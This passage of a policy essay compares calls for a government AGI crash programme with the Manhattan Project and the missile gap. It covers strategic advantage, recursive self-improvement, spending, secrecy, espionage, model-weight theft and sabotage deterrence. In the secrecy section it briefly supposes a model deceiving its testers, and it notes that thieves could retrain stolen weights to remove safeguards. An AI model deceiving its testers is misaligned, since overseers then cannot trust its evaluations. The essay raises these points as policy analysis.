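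The American economy produces somewhat more than $30 trillion a year. Even if the agencies spent their whole $5 billion in a single year, that would be less than 0.02% of GDP, compared with 0.4% for the atomic project at its peak. Aschenbrenner's forecast still has until 2028 to come true, but the Genesis Mission is not an early version of what he predicted, because it has no merged laboratory and no plan to reach AGI before China. It is also not evidence that Congress is willing to fund such a plan, since Congress has been reluctant to fund even the Genesis Mission.

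### Whether AGI would be decisive

Critics of the crash programme often begin by denying that AGI resembles a weapon. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage just by existing. Chessen is a former diplomat now at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They regard AGI as a general-purpose technology, one useful throughout the economy, and expect the country that applies it most widely to gain the most. They still want a very large national programme, but one modelled on the Apollo Moon programme, which was public and civilian.

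*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* compares AGI to electricity. No country could fight a modern war without electricity, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. Private firms developed most of it, and armies bought it like everyone else. The essay argues that if AGI becomes an ingredient of thousands of products, a government can keep its own weapons secret without controlling the industry that supplies the AGI.

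Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. The government built the bomb first, and private companies built power stations later. He expects superintelligence to follow the same order, with companies free to sell it once the dangerous period has passed.

His reply shows that a technology with many uses can also produce a decisive weapon, but it doesn't show that AGI will. The atomic project delivered a finished bomb that an aircraft could carry, whereas automated scientists would mostly deliver designs. People would still have to manufacture the drones, sensors and interceptors and teach soldiers to use them. The coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War was in weapons already in service with trained crews. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

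Aschenbrenner expects robots to build factories that build more robots, until the economy grows by tens of percent a year. But if victory depends on factories, reaching superintelligence first is only part of winning, and China is very good at manufacturing. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper on Chinese industry, warns that China can use openly available models throughout its manufacturing and learn from the resulting data, while needing the best chips less and less. Even successful limits on China's computing power for training might not prevent this. The country with the most advanced model could therefore still lose ground, which is hard to reconcile with the commission's 2024 advice to race for AGI.

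Hacking is the best exception, because an AI system that could break into enemy networks would need no factory. Aschenbrenner suggests that it might disable armed forces that lacked superintelligence, even if the attacker was only months ahead. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that this would work against nuclear forces, because many of China's are not connected to any network. They also point out that a country that expected to lose its deterrent might attack before that happened. Hacking could still do enormous damage, but a rival able to retaliate with nuclear weapons could refuse the attacker's demands, so the attacker would not have the decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner's argument requires.

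The Manhattan Project supports the case for a crash programme less than advocates suppose. The United States won the race for the bomb and had no nuclear rival for four years. During that time the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, kept control of eastern Europe and built its own bomb. Arbel and Tokson think that a country could turn a lead in AI into lasting victory only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do research, or threatening it with annihilation. American leaders did none of these things to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. An advocate could answer that the early bombs were few and that superintelligence would be much more useful. That may be right, but then the claim of decisive advantage rests on predictions about superintelligence and gets little support from the Manhattan Project.

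### A race without a finish line

A test showed that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competition over AI has no comparable endpoint. Countries keep adding capabilities, and whoever is ahead this year has to stay ahead next year. Officials could argue indefinitely about whether a system met the commission's definition of AGI, which requires it to outdo the best human minds at every task.

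A crash programme would be hard to manage without a single definite goal. The Manhattan Project had one, so Groves could turn down anything that did not help to produce a bomb. Chessen and Martell use Apollo as their model, but it also had a definite goal, landing a man on the Moon. Their own programme would have to deliver personalised education, better health care, more nuclear power and a national store of data, among other things, so nobody could say exactly when it had finished.

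A lead can still be valuable without a finish line, as the coalition's lead in the 1991 Gulf War very much was. Aschenbrenner also has a more precise threshold in mind than AGI. He cares most about the point when AI systems can do AI research themselves, after which he expects extremely fast progress. A government could roughly test for that by checking whether research continued at the same pace with almost no human involvement.

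### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Arbel and Tokson accept that this could create a lasting lead but doubt that it will. Of the arguments for a crash programme, the argument from recursive self-improvement depends least on AI resembling the bomb. It is also the best answer to the objection that a slightly better AI is only slightly more useful.

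The military advantage AGI would give the leader depends on the size of the lead and the speed of research. A century of military progress in under ten years is a little more than ten times the normal pace. At ten times the pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the gap Aschenbrenner gives for the Gulf War. A lead of two months equals only 20 months, and armies often fight with weapons much further apart in age than that. For two months to equal 20 years, research would have to run at 120 times the normal pace. Aschenbrenner's main comparison, the Gulf War, therefore works for a lead of years, but for a lead of months he has to assume either a far greater acceleration or a shortcut such as hacking.

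Arbel and Tokson say that the leader's advantage will last only if growth is exponential, and they give several reasons to doubt that it will be. Returns on research usually diminish. Under the known scaling laws, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model improves its performance by roughly the same amount. Research would also run into shortages of chips, factories and electricity, some of which would favour China. They overstate China's advantage in electricity when they say that it added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. Aschenbrenner's estimate that China took about a decade to add that much is much closer to the truth.

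They also expect competitors to catch up soon after starting the same process themselves. Whether that happens depends on how the pace of progress changes. Suppose that a second country follows the leader along the same path, six months behind. If ability on some measure doubles every six months, the leader will always be twice as able, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as able. Exponential growth therefore keeps the ratio constant, and the ratio grows only if each doubling takes less time than the last. The follower would catch up only if diminishing returns slowed progress or if it could copy the leader's work.

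Rivals have copied advances quickly so far. Arbel and Tokson note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, four months after OpenAI had shown with o1 that the approach worked. Even if progress ran at ten times the normal pace, a four-month lead would equal little more than three years of normal progress. Aschenbrenner would answer that OpenAI put o1 on sale, whereas rivals would learn nothing from a secure government project.

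Recursive self-improvement could make AGI decisive, but only if research speeds up enormously and rivals stay far enough behind. Aschenbrenner argues that this is possible but doesn't show that it is likely, and he admits that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow it. Someone who thinks it has even a small chance can still reasonably want the government to prepare, because the loss from coming second might be permanent. But preparing costs far less than a crash programme. In 1941, Roosevelt funded research without yet committing to build the factories.

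### What a state programme would add

The argument also depends on government effort changing when AGI arrives. Private companies already do most of the work on frontier models, and critics of the Manhattan Project comparison think this changes what the comparison means. Adam Tooze, an economic historian, writes in an October 2026 column for the *Financial Times* that the Manhattan Project was the perfect example of industrial policy run by state experts. He says AI comes from a later period, when research budgets had moved from public to private hands. In his account, technology companies first funded AI with their own cash and now increasingly depend on Wall Street. He describes its leading figures as businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest, whereas the atomic project had scientists, soldiers and officials.

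Private companies such as DuPont were also essential to the Manhattan Project, so using contractors to build AGI would not in itself be new. Aschenbrenner expects the AI companies to work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and he notes that Boeing's B-29 bomber cost more to develop than the atomic bomb it carried. He concedes that his project would leave far more in private hands than any earlier programme to build weapons of mass destruction did.

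AI companies have customers besides the government, unlike DuPont when it made plutonium for the Manhattan Project. DuPont would have stopped if the government had stopped paying, because it could not have sold plutonium to anyone else. AI companies would carry on, because businesses and consumers pay for their products and investors expect more customers to come. A state programme would therefore mostly redirect work that is already under way.

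A government programme might still save time by combining the chips and researchers of companies that now duplicate one another's work, and by speeding up permits for power stations. But a merged AI laboratory would be under pressure to choose one approach, whereas the atomic project under Groves pursued three ways of making bomb material at once. Chessen and Martell's proposal is closer to Groves's approach. It would use public money to fund kinds of AI that companies neglect because most private investment goes into one family of models.

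The priority rating that the commission wanted would probably help AI less than such a rating helped the bomb. A rating moves one buyer ahead of others, and in 1942 the others were mostly making ordinary weapons. The big technology companies are already the main buyers of advanced AI chips, so rating all of them would barely change each one's place in the queue, and rating only one would take chips from the rest. A rating could help more with electrical equipment, because AI companies compete with many other customers for it.

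Aschenbrenner compares leaving superintelligence to company chiefs with giving Elon Musk command of the nuclear arsenal, an argument about control that does not depend on speed. Gibbons has a similar worry about the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who can each decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. But she points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, according to polls. So a government project would not necessarily spread power among more people. Aschenbrenner trusts the courts, Congress and the habits of the armed forces to restrain a president, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's senior officials. Those are better safeguards than a company board, but somebody would have to build them into the programme.

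### The spending comparison

Advocates of a large programme often cite the Manhattan Project's spending of 0.4% of GDP to show that the country could afford one. Chessen and Martell convert this to about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* attributes the same figure to Aschenbrenner and notes that it roughly matched the yearly investment promised for Stargate, a single private data-centre venture. The figure is now a little low, since 0.4% of a GDP somewhat above $30 trillion is about $125 billion.

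Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. The *Financial Times* compiled that total after the companies' first-quarter results, Tom's Hardware reported in 2026. It is more than 2% of GDP, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak.

The two figures measure different things. The companies' total is worldwide and includes Amazon's warehouses as well as data centres. Many of those data centres handle ordinary cloud computing or run existing models for customers, which brings nobody closer to AGI. But the total counts only capital spending, so it leaves out most wages and electricity, which the atomic project's total included. It also leaves out other firms. The companies compete, so they sometimes pay several times for the same discovery, and they can cut their plans if investors lose patience. The wartime money served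 one purpose and did not depend on sales. It also came from an economy already straining to supply a world war, so 0.4% was a greater sacrifice than it would be now.

Private spending is very large even after generous allowances for all this. If about one dollar in six of the $725 billion went towards more capable models, these four companies alone would match the atomic project's peak share. The companies do not publish the actual proportion.

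By the same arithmetic, a government could add little with money alone. A new public programme of $125 billion a year would raise the four companies' combined capital spending by about 17%, and some of that money would only push up the price of already scarce chips. In 1942, by contrast, federal money turned a few university laboratories into an industry. To argue that a state programme would bring AGI much sooner, advocates would need to show that pooling the companies' work or removing obstacles to new power stations would save a lot of time. Neither Aschenbrenner nor the commission has tried to estimate how much.

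## Secrecy in the atomic project and in AI development

A crash programme can keep its lead only if rivals cannot copy its work, so Aschenbrenner wants the American AGI project housed at a secure site with much tighter security than AI companies have now. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, whose security officers tried to hide the project from other countries, protect its scientists' findings, and stop insiders from sharing information with each other. They hid the project well from Germany and Japan, but the Soviet Union obtained the design of the bomb. They also restricted insiders so effectively that the government's own decisions suffered.

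### Hiding the project in the 1940s

German and Japanese spies never got inside the project, according to the US Department of Energy history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (OSTI, 1995). German physicists heard only rumours of a bomb project in Britain or America.

The Soviet Union knew about the Allied work on an atomic bomb almost from the start. In September 1941, nearly a year before the army set up the Manhattan Engineer District, Moscow received a summary of the British MAUD report, probably from John Cairncross, a minister's private secretary. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks the summary may have reached Moscow slightly before American scientists knew the British results. Lyman Briggs, who then ran the American programme, had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. They heard about it when Mark Oliphant, a physicist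 from the British project, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had replied.

Secrecy also alerted the Soviets to the project. Georgii Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that British and American papers on fission had suddenly become scarce, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to warn him. Ord dates the Soviet discovery to 1940, which is hard to reconcile with Flerov's letter, but he reasonably points out that the Americans may have had no realistic way to avoid it.

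American officials made a more avoidable mistake with the Smyth Report, a government account published in August 1945 and meant to settle which facts scientists could discuss. The first version had a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and slows or stops the reaction. Officials cut the sentence from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and realised that the problem was important.

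The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb was possible, which was perhaps the most valuable secret. Ord compares governments before the bombing to bidders in an auction where the losers also have to pay. A country could spend a fortune on a bomb and get nothing, so most held back. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme immediately after Hiroshima, once it knew that the money would buy a weapon.

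### What the Soviet spies obtained

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, worked in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos from August 1944. He gave the Soviets detailed documents on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with explosives. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, separately volunteered to spy for them that autumn, and David Greenglass, an army machinist, described the explosive parts he worked on. None of the three knew the others were spying, so the Soviets could check their reports against one another. Atomic espionage produced 10,000 typed pages in total, according to one Soviet estimate.

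Groves's main defence was compartmentalisation, the rule that people should know only what their own jobs required. This did little to stop Fuchs, whose job required him to know how the bomb worked. In a letter reproduced by Wellerstein (2012) in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Groves admits that he cleared people despite considerable doubt about their loyalty, mostly because the project needed their skills. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the project's leaders cared more about avoiding domestic political oversight than about preventing espionage.

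On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb almost identical to the one the Americans had tested in New Mexico. OSTI estimates that spying saved the Soviets at least 12 to 18 months, and Ord cites estimates of one to two years. Without spies, the test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951, and the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years instead of four.

The spies could pass on designs, but the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors. According to Ord, Fuchs had given them a very detailed account of the implosion bomb by October 1945, almost four years before their first test. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, said that uranium seized in Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. That is close to the lower estimates of how much time the spies saved.

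### What insiders could not discuss

After the war Groves persuaded President Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. He relied on a secret British and American effort to buy up the world's uranium, and claimed in December 1945 that it controlled 97% of output. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how secrecy protected this forecast from criticism. Leo Szilard and two senior scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, all thought the Soviets could find good ore and build a bomb fairly quickly, but the rules on who could discuss what stopped them from arguing the point properly. Groves won other arguments by telling opponents that they did not know the facts, which he had often kept from them.

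Secrecy also kept military planners from knowing the size of their own country's arsenal. In January 1946 they drew up a plan to attack 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves. The United States had about seven at the end of that year. Secrecy similarly kept many officials from seeing the intelligence that later disproved the missile gap.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left Los Alamos in December 1944, had joined to deter a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. Late that year James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that Germany had no bomb project, and Rotblat asked to go home.

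The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented some of the conversations in it. The officer conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened him with arrest if he revealed his reasons. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland.

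This account may be too tidy. According to Wellerstein, Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown thinks the British partly pushed Rotblat out. They were quarrelling with Groves over French scientists who wanted to visit Paris, and Chadwick could ease the dispute by removing everyone on his team who was not British. That would change why Rotblat left, but he still had to keep quiet about Germany.

The silence mattered because other scientists had joined for the same reason. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit news of the Alsos findings so that the scientists would keep working. It is hard to know how many would have left if they had heard the news. Rotblat's colleagues mostly told him they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project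 should stop but feared for their careers if they said so alone. This last group might have acted differently if they had known how many colleagues agreed.

On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified until the United States had published its terms and given Japan a chance to surrender. *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) traces the petition's route. Groves insisted that it go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves kept it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

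Officers at Oak Ridge stopped people from circulating the petition because it implied that the United States had a usable bomb. That was a sensible reason to keep it out of the newspapers, but not to keep it from Truman, who already knew about the bomb. Compartmentalisation also meant fewer people could sign, since most workers did not know what they were making. The petition might well have failed anyway, because Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence had already advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

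### Hiding an AI project

Germany never discovered Oak Ridge, despite the site's huge demand for electricity, but a large AI project would be much harder to hide. The biggest data centres draw hundreds of megawatts, and satellites can photograph their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A government could build underground, but satellites might still detect the construction work and the electricity supply.

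Satellite pictures cannot show what the computers are doing, however. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, so a government that took over existing data centres could begin a crash programme without building anything. Foreign analysts might look, as Flerov did, for well-known researchers who have stopped publishing, but they would learn less than he did because AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons. They could therefore judge fairly well whether a country was capable of a crash programme and still not know whether it had started one.

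### How AI knowledge spreads

AI companies have given away many of their advances. Arbel and Tokson cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Companies also hire each other's researchers and build on open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek based some smaller versions of R1 on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

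A company can reveal that an approach works just by selling a product that uses it. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which uses extra computation to work through a problem before it answers. Researchers had long suspected that this would help. OpenAI said little about its methods, but o1 showed that the approach worked, and competitors shifted their efforts to it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

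This is very like what Ord says about Hiroshima, though the four months between the releases may be misleading. DeepSeek may have started before it saw o1, in which case it learned less from OpenAI's release than the dates suggest. OpenAI also had o1 for some time before releasing it, so DeepSeek was probably more than four months behind.

Competitors can learn more from a product through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's abilities. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on an industrial scale. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Those numbers come from a competitor, and they measure how much text the companies collected,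 not how much their models improved. Arbel and Tokson also note that DeepSeek's V3 model often identifies itself as ChatGPT and repeats GPT-4's jokes. That is weaker evidence, since the public web contains a lot of ChatGPT's writing and any model trained on it might do the same.

A secret government project could avoid most of these leaks. It would publish no papers, and without outside customers nobody could distil its models. Spies and departing staff could still leak its secrets. Some industries have protected a lead for decades, and Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. They think those leads lasted because they depended on factories, enormous investment and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned on the job and hard to write down. AI research depends less on such things, but training a frontier model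 takes a huge number of chips and engineers who know how to keep them working together.

### What stolen weights would give a thief

Fuchs gave the Soviets a design, and they needed years of industrial work to turn it into a bomb. Stolen model weights would be much closer to a finished weapon. A thief with enough suitable chips could run the model almost at once. The thief could also train it further, for example to remove its safeguards, or use its outputs to train other models.

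A thief who stole a model's weights would still need chips, which limit how many copies he can run and how quickly. A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power could have the same model and get far less work out of it. The thief would also lack the training data, the records of failed experiments and the tacit skill of the people who built the model, so he would find it hard to make the next one. If the original company kept improving its models, he would have to steal again to keep up.

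Theft matters most if AI reaches the recursive self-improvement that Aschenbrenner expects. A stolen chatbot soon becomes outdated, but a stolen model that could do AI research might supply some of the skill the thief lacks. The thief would then have nearly everything except the chips. The more decisive a model is, the stronger the case for protecting it and the more a rival will spend to steal it.

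### Tighter security and its costs

In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner lists the kinds of attack AI companies would have to withstand. Attackers have stolen government security-clearance files, slipped malicious code into updates for widely used software, and exposed the data of 110 million customers through a heating and ventilation system. Spies also bribe and threaten employees. Arbel and Tokson agree that AI companies are easier targets than classified nuclear sites, but they favor the opposite policy because they conclude that faster American progress would mainly bring China comparable systems sooner.

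Ord guesses that even with security as good as Los Alamos had, key ideas would leak between two months and two years after a breakthrough. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving the leader almost no time for safety work. He therefore rejects the plan of building powerful AI first and working out how to control it just before it reaches general intelligence. He thinks safety research has to go on alongside development.

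The atomic record supports Ord's estimate of the leaks better than his inference that the lead is tiny. The Soviets had the main ideas by 1945 but did not test a bomb until 1949. China, however, already has data centres and many good researchers, so an important idea could be most of what a Chinese laboratory lacked. Ord's advice is sound for AI mainly because AI needs less new industry than the bomb did. Following it would also do little harm if he is wrong, since early safety work is still useful to a country with a long lead.

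Secrecy can also harm safety by hiding who is ahead. A reader commenting on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* pointed out that if both sides kept their secrets perfectly, each would cautiously assume that the other was level and spend as little on safety as it dared. Spying could calm both sides if it showed that the rival was far behind, as British intelligence on Germany might have done if Groves had been willing to act on it. But it could also show that the rival was close, and an agent who learns how fast a laboratory is moving may well steal its model weights too.

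Zaidi and Dafoe are more concerned with who gains power inside the government. Groves began by building factories and ended up with influence over intelligence, foreign policy and the choice of experts who advised on both. When news of Soviet spies broke in February 1946, public support for international control of the bomb fell and his position grew stronger. Zaidi and Dafoe accept that secrecy sometimes helps diplomacy, because leaders can privately make offers that voters would punish. Still, they advise governments to extend secrecy reluctantly, listen to a wide range of views and keep technical experts involved in the main decisions.

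A secret AGI project would badly need that advice. If one of its researchers found signs that a model was deceiving its testers, outside scientists could not examine the evidence, and the researcher might have to send it through the managers whose schedule it threatened, as Szilard had to send his petition through Groves. The project could reduce this danger by keeping the weights and the most valuable methods secret while sharing safety findings with outside reviewers who have security clearances. This would weaken secrecy somewhat, because some findings would reveal what the model could do. But some warnings can be passed on without revealing anything to a rival, as Szilard's petition could have been shown to Truman without telling the Soviets anything.

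### Whether a crash programme would invite sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would try to stop a crash programme before it succeeded. If the United States gathered its chips and researchers to build superintelligence, Chinese leaders would have strong reasons to stop the project. Success might allow the Americans to dominate China, and if they lost control of the system, China might suffer along with everyone else. American leaders would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese project.

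Sabotage could begin with hacking that quietly spoils a training run and go as far as attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on this threat to produce the deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The rest of their strategy, as Hatz summarises it, is to make the United States more competitive in AI and keep dangerous systems away from rogue actors, so they are not asking anyone to stop developing AI.

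The Allied attacks on Germany's heavy water show that governments will sabotage a rival's project out of fear alone, since Germany was not building a bomb. It is less certain that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack, for example from submarines, so it does not need to know exactly what its enemy is planning. A saboteur needs to know more because it has to act before the other side finishes. As Rehman pointed out, nothing like the radioactive traces of the 1949 Soviet bomb test would reveal a superintelligence, and a government might attack an ordinary project or miss the dangerous one.

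Sabotage may also fail to do enough damage. Engineers keep copies of weights and can restart a spoiled training run or move the work to another site. Destroying many data centres would set a project back much further, but it would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

Baum and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, in effect recommend the opposite threat. They suggest that AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each promised to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. If the powers believed these promises, they would be afraid to sabotage each other, which would weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on.

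A supporter can reply that sabotage could deter a government even if it might fail or do only temporary damage. A government may decide against a costly sprint if hackers are likely to ruin several months of work, and hacking carries less risk of war than bombing. That is plausible, but the threat would deter only a government that was really planning a sprint. A Chinese official who took the Department of Energy's talk of "Super Intelligence" literally might recommend sabotaging a programme that was not intended to build it.

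## The missile gap: how the estimates went wrong

In the late 1950s, American officials mistakenly took Soviet boasts about missiles largely at face value and prepared for a force that hardly existed.

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. Two days later an American U-2 spy plane photographed the launch site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and on 4 October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The first test flight of Atlas, the American ICBM, had failed that June.

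In November the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. The journalist Fred Kaplan gives these figures in his history of nuclear strategy, in a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the episode.

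The main fear was a surprise attack. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but it relied on bombers at a limited number of airfields to deliver most of them, and nothing could stop a missile in flight. By 1959 American analysts thought that about 100 Soviet ICBMs could destroy almost all the bomber bases. With 500, Soviet leaders might believe they could attack without suffering much in return.

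Also in November, a committee of outside experts under Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report. The Gaither Report warned that American bombers might be vulnerable to Soviet ICBMs as early as 1959. It urged him to plan for 600 ICBMs instead of 80 and to pay for fallout shelters across the country. Parts of the report soon leaked, and Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, led the calls to publish it. According to Kaplan, the committee had no way of knowing how little evidence supported the intelligence estimates.

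Many of the people who worked on the problem were sincerely afraid. Daniel Ellsberg spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, and returned permanently the next year. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recalls that nearly everyone there was obsessed with preventing a Soviet surprise attack. He worked seventy-hour weeks, and he and another young economist did not join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. RAND relied on the Air Force for both money and secret data, but their decision to forgo the pension suggests that they were not exaggerating the threat for personal gain.

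The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a formerly secret CIA history.

In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the new Secretary of Defense, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. A year earlier his predecessor had said that the Soviets might soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, so Democrats suspected a trick. Senator Lyndon Johnson summoned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, to explain the change. Dulles replied that the agencies also had more evidence than before, but the senators remained sceptical. John F. Kennedy made the missile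 gap a theme of his presidential campaign that year.

Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed. In his last State of the Union message, in January 1961, he said that an earlier scare about Soviet bombers had been a fiction and that the missile gap looked like another. But he could not prove that there was no gap, partly because he had stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. Bird and Bird attribute this to Soviet protests and to hopes for an arms agreement. On 1 May 1960, after flights had resumed, the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected missile sites. One of them was Plesetsk, in the far north, which turned out to be the only place where the Soviets had deployed ICBMs. The flights over Soviet territory then ended.

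### What the agencies forecast

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agreed judgement of the American intelligence agencies on a question, with dissents in footnotes. The table compares successive estimates with the actual Soviet force at each date. Parkinson and Potter give the actual numbers, which analysts worked out later in the 1960s. The August 1960 forecasts come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

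| Date of estimate | Target date | Main forecast | Army and Navy | Air Force | Actually deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | End of 1962 | 500 | No separate figure | No separate figure | Between 38 and 91 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | Low end of range | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | Low end of range | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 | 4 |
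| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 (CIA) | 200 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | No separate figure | About 50 | 4 (mid-1961) |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | No separate figure | 250 | 91 |

The 1957 forecast counts missiles and the later ones count launchers. Launchers matter more for a surprise attack, because they limit how many missiles a country can fire at once.

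The forecasts for mid-1961 were much worse than those for mid-1963. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to have at least 35 times as many launchers in mid-1961 as they actually had, but their forecast for mid-1963 was only about four or five times the actual number. They correctly predicted a build-up but expected it much too early. By September 1961 they had much better evidence, and their range for mid-1963 included the true figure.

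The Army and Navy came closest to the real force in June 1961, though in August 1960 they had forecast more than ten times that number. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay describes such dissents as sidelined. The dissents were included in the estimates, where officials with the right clearance could read them, but the public argument was mostly about the larger figures.

### Why the forecasts were too high

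The agencies had very little evidence. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1950s Western intelligence had no source inside the missile programme. The U-2 had photographed the test ranges well but missed most of the places where the Soviets might deploy missiles. In early 1960 a joint working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only Tyuratam, the test range. At most a dozen CIA analysts worked full-time on deployment. Roland Inlow, who led much of the work, thought that even tripling their number would bring little progress within a year.

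Analysts had no evidence of what the Soviets were building, so they estimated what the Soviets could build. They measured the floor space of likely factories from photographs, assumed workers would get faster with practice, and calculated how many missiles the plants could turn out. For the February 1960 estimate, they based the low forecast on the output of one factory and the high forecast on two. The State Department's published text of that estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), also takes into account what Soviet rulers might think feasible by 1961. The August estimate, which the department published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, acknowledges that analysts had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were producing ICBMs.

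These calculations show roughly what a determined government could have done, but not whether the Soviet government had decided to do it. In the technical annex to the June 1961 estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, analysts calculated that one large factory could have made 200 to 300 ICBMs by the middle of that year, although they still did not know which factory was making them.

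The number 500 had an even weaker basis. In 1956 the agencies had predicted that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years, partly because American studies suggested that an attack on the United States would need about that many. When the bombers did not appear, Kaplan writes, Air Force intelligence in effect crossed out "bombers" and wrote in "ICBMs". The analysts still held the belief about Soviet aims that had produced the bomber forecast.

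The same belief persisted despite a warning in 1959. A panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by that summer, but they had carried out 25. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash programme. But its members still thought the Soviets might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, almost as many as the agencies had predicted in 1957.

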